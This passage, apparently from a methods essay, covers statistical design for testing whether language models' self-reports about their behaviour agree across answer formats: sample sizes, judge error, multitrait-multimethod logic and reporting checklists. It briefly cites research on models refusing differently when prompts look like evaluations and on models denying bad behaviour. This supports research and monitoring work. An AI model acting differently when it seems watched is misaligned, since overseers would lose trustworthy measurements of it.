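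A conclusion about self-knowledge is independent of format only if dF and dFC are close to zero, though the a terms can be large. The researcher also sets a cut-off for numeric answers in advance, such as 50 out of 100. To test whether the reports contain anything specific to the model, the researcher can add a term for whether the question was about the model or about AI systems in general, and let that term change the effect of B.

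Researchers already use models of this kind to study other questions about language models. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the effect of a prompt depends on the type of conditional sentence, which has the same structure as a format-by-class interaction. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests whether a prompt that looks like an evaluation affects refusals differently in different versions of a model. The researchers had specified that interaction in advance and estimated it at +0.67 in log-odds (95% interval 0.39 to 0.94). They warn that the method can make the interval too narrow when there are few items, and their pilot had only 20. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes R code for a basic version, in which each row of data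 is one response to one item in an independent session.

### How many items?

Miller gives the formulas for comparing two models, and they apply equally to two formats. If both formats use the same items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

SE = √(variance of the item-by-item differences / number of items)

Score a correct report as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the two formats disagree in correctness on 20% of items, the difference is +1 or −1 on those items and 0 on the rest. When the two accuracies are close, the variance is about 0.20, so with 400 shared items

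95% margin = 1.96 × √(0.20 / 400) = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points

With a separate set of 400 items for each format and 80% accuracy in both,

95% margin = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points

Testing both formats on the same items gives a smaller margin of error and needs half as many items. At 20 runs per item, that saves 8,000 ground-truth runs. The margin shrinks because the formats tend to be right on the same items. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 32% of items and the margin would be 5.5 points, as it is with separate items.

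These margins apply to a difference the researcher has already observed. For a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, that difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 6.3 points with 400 shared items. Detecting a 5-point difference that reliably would take about 630 items.

Testing whether the effect of format differs between two classes of items takes many more items than comparing the formats overall. With 200 items in each class, the difference between formats has a standard error of 3.2 points in each class, and the comparison of those two differences has a margin of error of 8.8 points. Halving that margin to 4.4 points would take 1,600 items, 800 in each class. A study with enough items to compare formats may therefore be far too small to show that a format helps on only one class.

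Similar items add less information than the same number of unrelated items. Kaplan used 30 questions with six paraphrases each, and counted each question, not each paraphrase, as one independent unit. If the 400 items were 100 questions in four versions each, and the differences correlated at 0.5 across versions of the same question, the margin would rise from 4.4 to 6.9 points. In Miller's data from a reading test with several questions per passage, accounting for such clustering tripled the standard error.

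Grading free-text answers adds the grader's errors to the results. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that more items can't reduce the error caused by disagreement between judges. If the choice of judge shifts the measured difference between formats with a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin of error with 400 items and one judge is 7.3 points. Using 4,000 items would lower it only to 6.0, while keeping 400 items and using three judges would lower it to 5.5.

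Messing's measurements suggest this can be a serious problem. On a safety benchmark, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. In the tests of safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance on the safety benchmark, but we can't assume the same for a self-report test, since changing the prompt in the injection experiments moved accuracy by 20 points or more.

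Kaplan argues that a judge's mistakes largely cancel when the same judge rates a model before and after a change. They don't cancel in a comparison of free-text and yes/no answers, because only the free text needs a judge. Having humans grade a sample can show how much of the difference comes from grading.

Showing that two formats agree also takes enough data. With 400 items and an observed difference of 1 point, the 95% interval runs from −3.4 to +5.4, so a researcher who had set the limit at 5 points could not claim that the formats agree. With 600 items, the interval would be −2.6 to +4.6, which is within the limit. Ferrara used a test of this kind on more than 11,000 pairs of trials to show that any ability to report altered activations raised AUROC by less than 0.15 percentage points.

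### Same behaviour, different formats

Psychologists have long had to separate what a test measures from how it measures it. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue that every test score reflects both a trait, such as honesty, and a method, such as ratings by classmates. Separating the two requires measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods.

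They then compare the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially, and more strongly than measures of different traits by different methods. Ideally, they should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. The pattern of correlations between traits should look the same whichever method is used.

The conclusions of many tests do depend on the format. In one study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske discuss, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of the same trait. The low correlation between the two measures of courtesy suggests that the ratings reflected the method more than the trait, so the 0.74 correlation may not show that courteous children are honest.

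For a language model, behaviours replace traits and formats replace methods. Besides asking whether the model will give way on each exam question, the researcher could ask whether its answer will be longer than 100 words, which probably has little to do with giving way. The table shows correlations across questions for two invented results. The yes/no score is the share of yes answers over several wordings.

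| Reports compared | Mostly behaviour | Mostly format |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way by yes/no, giving way by rate | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Long answer by yes/no, long answer by rate | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Giving way and long answer, both by yes/no | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Giving way and long answer, both by rate | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Giving way in one format, long answer in the other | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the last column, the model's replies depend more on how the researcher asks than on the behaviour itself. For example, the model might give a high rate for any behaviour it is asked about when a question looks difficult.

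Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, applied this reasoning to 41 language models. They used scales to measure how readily models claim distress and other experiences that training discourages them from claiming, and how readily they claim warmth, absorption and meaning. Each scale had three versions that shared no text. Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 across versions, while scores on different scales correlated at 0.27.

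This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on particular sentences. But all three versions asked for ratings of statements, so it doesn't show that the scores would be similar with free-text or forced-choice answers. Asking about the model's own functional counterpart of each state had a much larger effect. The resulting ranking of the models correlated with the original at only 0.60 on the first scale and 0.43 on the second.

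Different question formats can give the same result and still be wrong about how a model behaves, so a test also has to measure the behaviour itself. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* includes a matrix that compares models' self-ratings with their scores on a human personality questionnaire. Both are self-reports, so finding the gap between self-report and behaviour required ratings of the models' replies.

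Low correlations between formats can also come from noise. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that Campbell and Fiske's raw correlations mix measurement error with real differences, and they estimate the error from several indicators of each trait. Using several wordings per format can provide a similar estimate. In the simplest correction, a correlation of 0.45 between formats with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 becomes 0.45 / √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.69.

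No correction will help if a format produces almost no variation in the answers. In another dataset that Campbell and Fiske discuss, people rated themselves so favourably that the range of their ratings shrank, which helped weaken their agreement with other people's ratings. A model that answers "0 out of 100" to every question is an extreme case.

### What each outcome permits

| Outcome | What the researcher can conclude |
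|---|---|
| Formats agree within the limit and beat the baselines | The model can predict this behaviour, and the conclusion holds for these formats and item classes |
| Formats differ only in bias | They carry about the same information, but the share of "yes" answers says little about what the model knows |
| Formats differ in discrimination | The score depends on the format, so each needs its own result; cues, extra reasoning, coarse answers or grading errors may explain the difference |
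| Formats differ only on one item class | The conclusion is independent of format for the other classes, and the exception needs a test on new items |
| Formats agree, but questions about AI systems in general do as well | The model can predict the behaviour, but there is no evidence of knowledge specific to it |
| No format beats the baselines | There is no evidence that these questions elicit useful self-knowledge |
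| The intervals are wider than the limit | Neither agreement nor disagreement; the test needs more items, wordings or judges |

The row on baselines permits a stronger conclusion if the researcher has shown that the test can detect self-knowledge when it is present. Kaplan runs a similar check for changes in behaviour by training models on known amounts of harmful advice and confirming that the test detects them. Ferrara's trained model served the same purpose. For the exam questions, the researcher could train a model on records of when it gives way, measure its behaviour again, and check that its predictions beat the baselines in all three formats. If they beat the baselines only in the yes/no format, an untrained model's failure in free text is weak evidence that it lacks self-knowledge.

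### What to report

Kim and Kang provide an eight-item checklist for comparing stated confidence with token confidence, plus one item for tests in which the model rates an answer the researcher supplied. The last column gives the counterpart for predictions of behaviour.

| Choice | What to report about confidence | Counterpart for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer | The prompt and settings of the runs behind the ground truth |
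| Scored answer | That token confidence and the label of right or wrong both refer to the model's own answer | That the prediction and the ground truth refer to the same model version and reasoning setting |
| Scoring context | The full prompt under which the researcher read token confidence, including the chat template, and where the answer starts | The full prompt for each format |
| Token aggregation | How the token probabilities were combined | How repeated reports or paired choices were combined |
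| Correctness rule | The marking rule and the answer format | What counts as giving way, including partial cases |
| Metrics | A ranking measure such as AUROC as well as ECE | Discrimination as well as bias and calibration |
| Estimator | The version of ECE and its bins | Any adjustment to hit or false alarm rates of 0 or 1 |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals for the gap; call one score better only where both intervals exclude zero | Paired intervals for the differences between formats |
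| Supplied answer | Its source and exact text | The source and exact text of any transcript shown to the model |

Some of these choices matter more than others. In Kim and Kang's experiments, switching between versions of ECE changed the gap between the two kinds of confidence by at most 0.027, about a tenth of the effect of changing the context. A report on a test of behaviour should also give the number of wordings, the judges, the baselines, and the counts of refusals, neutral answers and unreadable replies.

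### Do formats measure different abilities?

A critic could object that answering yes or no, estimating a rate and describing one's behaviour require different abilities, so combining these formats hides a real difference. The physicist Percy Bridgman took a strict version of this view in 1927, arguing that each way of measuring something defines its own concept.

Campbell and Fiske reply that they need only partial agreement between methods. A researcher who uses a single method cannot tell the trait from the effects of the method. But they accept that a method effect can be interesting in itself. For example, a tendency to deny bad behaviour gets in the way of measuring self-knowledge, but it is the main subject of a study of honesty. Marsh and colleagues go further and analyse traits and methods symmetrically, without assuming that the method is only a source of error.

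The objection is right about averaging. If a model has a d' of 2.0 in free text and 0.4 in yes/no, the average of 1.2 describes neither format. The procedure above doesn't require an average, because dF measures the difference between formats directly. Combining the formats makes sense only after the researcher has shown that their results agree within the limit.

A difference in discrimination still doesn't prove that there are two abilities. Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities when two methods disagree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or there is no single trait to measure. To choose between these, a researcher can remove the ordinary causes of the difference one at a time, for example by letting the model reason as much before a yes/no answer as it does in free text, and by using a second judge. If the difference disappears, it came from the extra reasoning or the grading.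 If it remains, and the model also does better in the same format on new items and other behaviours, separate abilities become a more plausible explanation.

The training experiment by Steyvers and colleagues comes closest to such a test so far, but its two tasks differed in timing as well as format.

Three formats can't represent all possible formats. Kishore's simulation shows a similar limit for models. Treating its three models as the entire instrument raised reliability from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure applies only to those three models' answers.

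A single format is enough for some purposes. A developer who plans to monitor a model with yes/no questions needs the yes/no results, and a d' of 2.0 in free text is useful only if the developer is willing to ask for free text instead.
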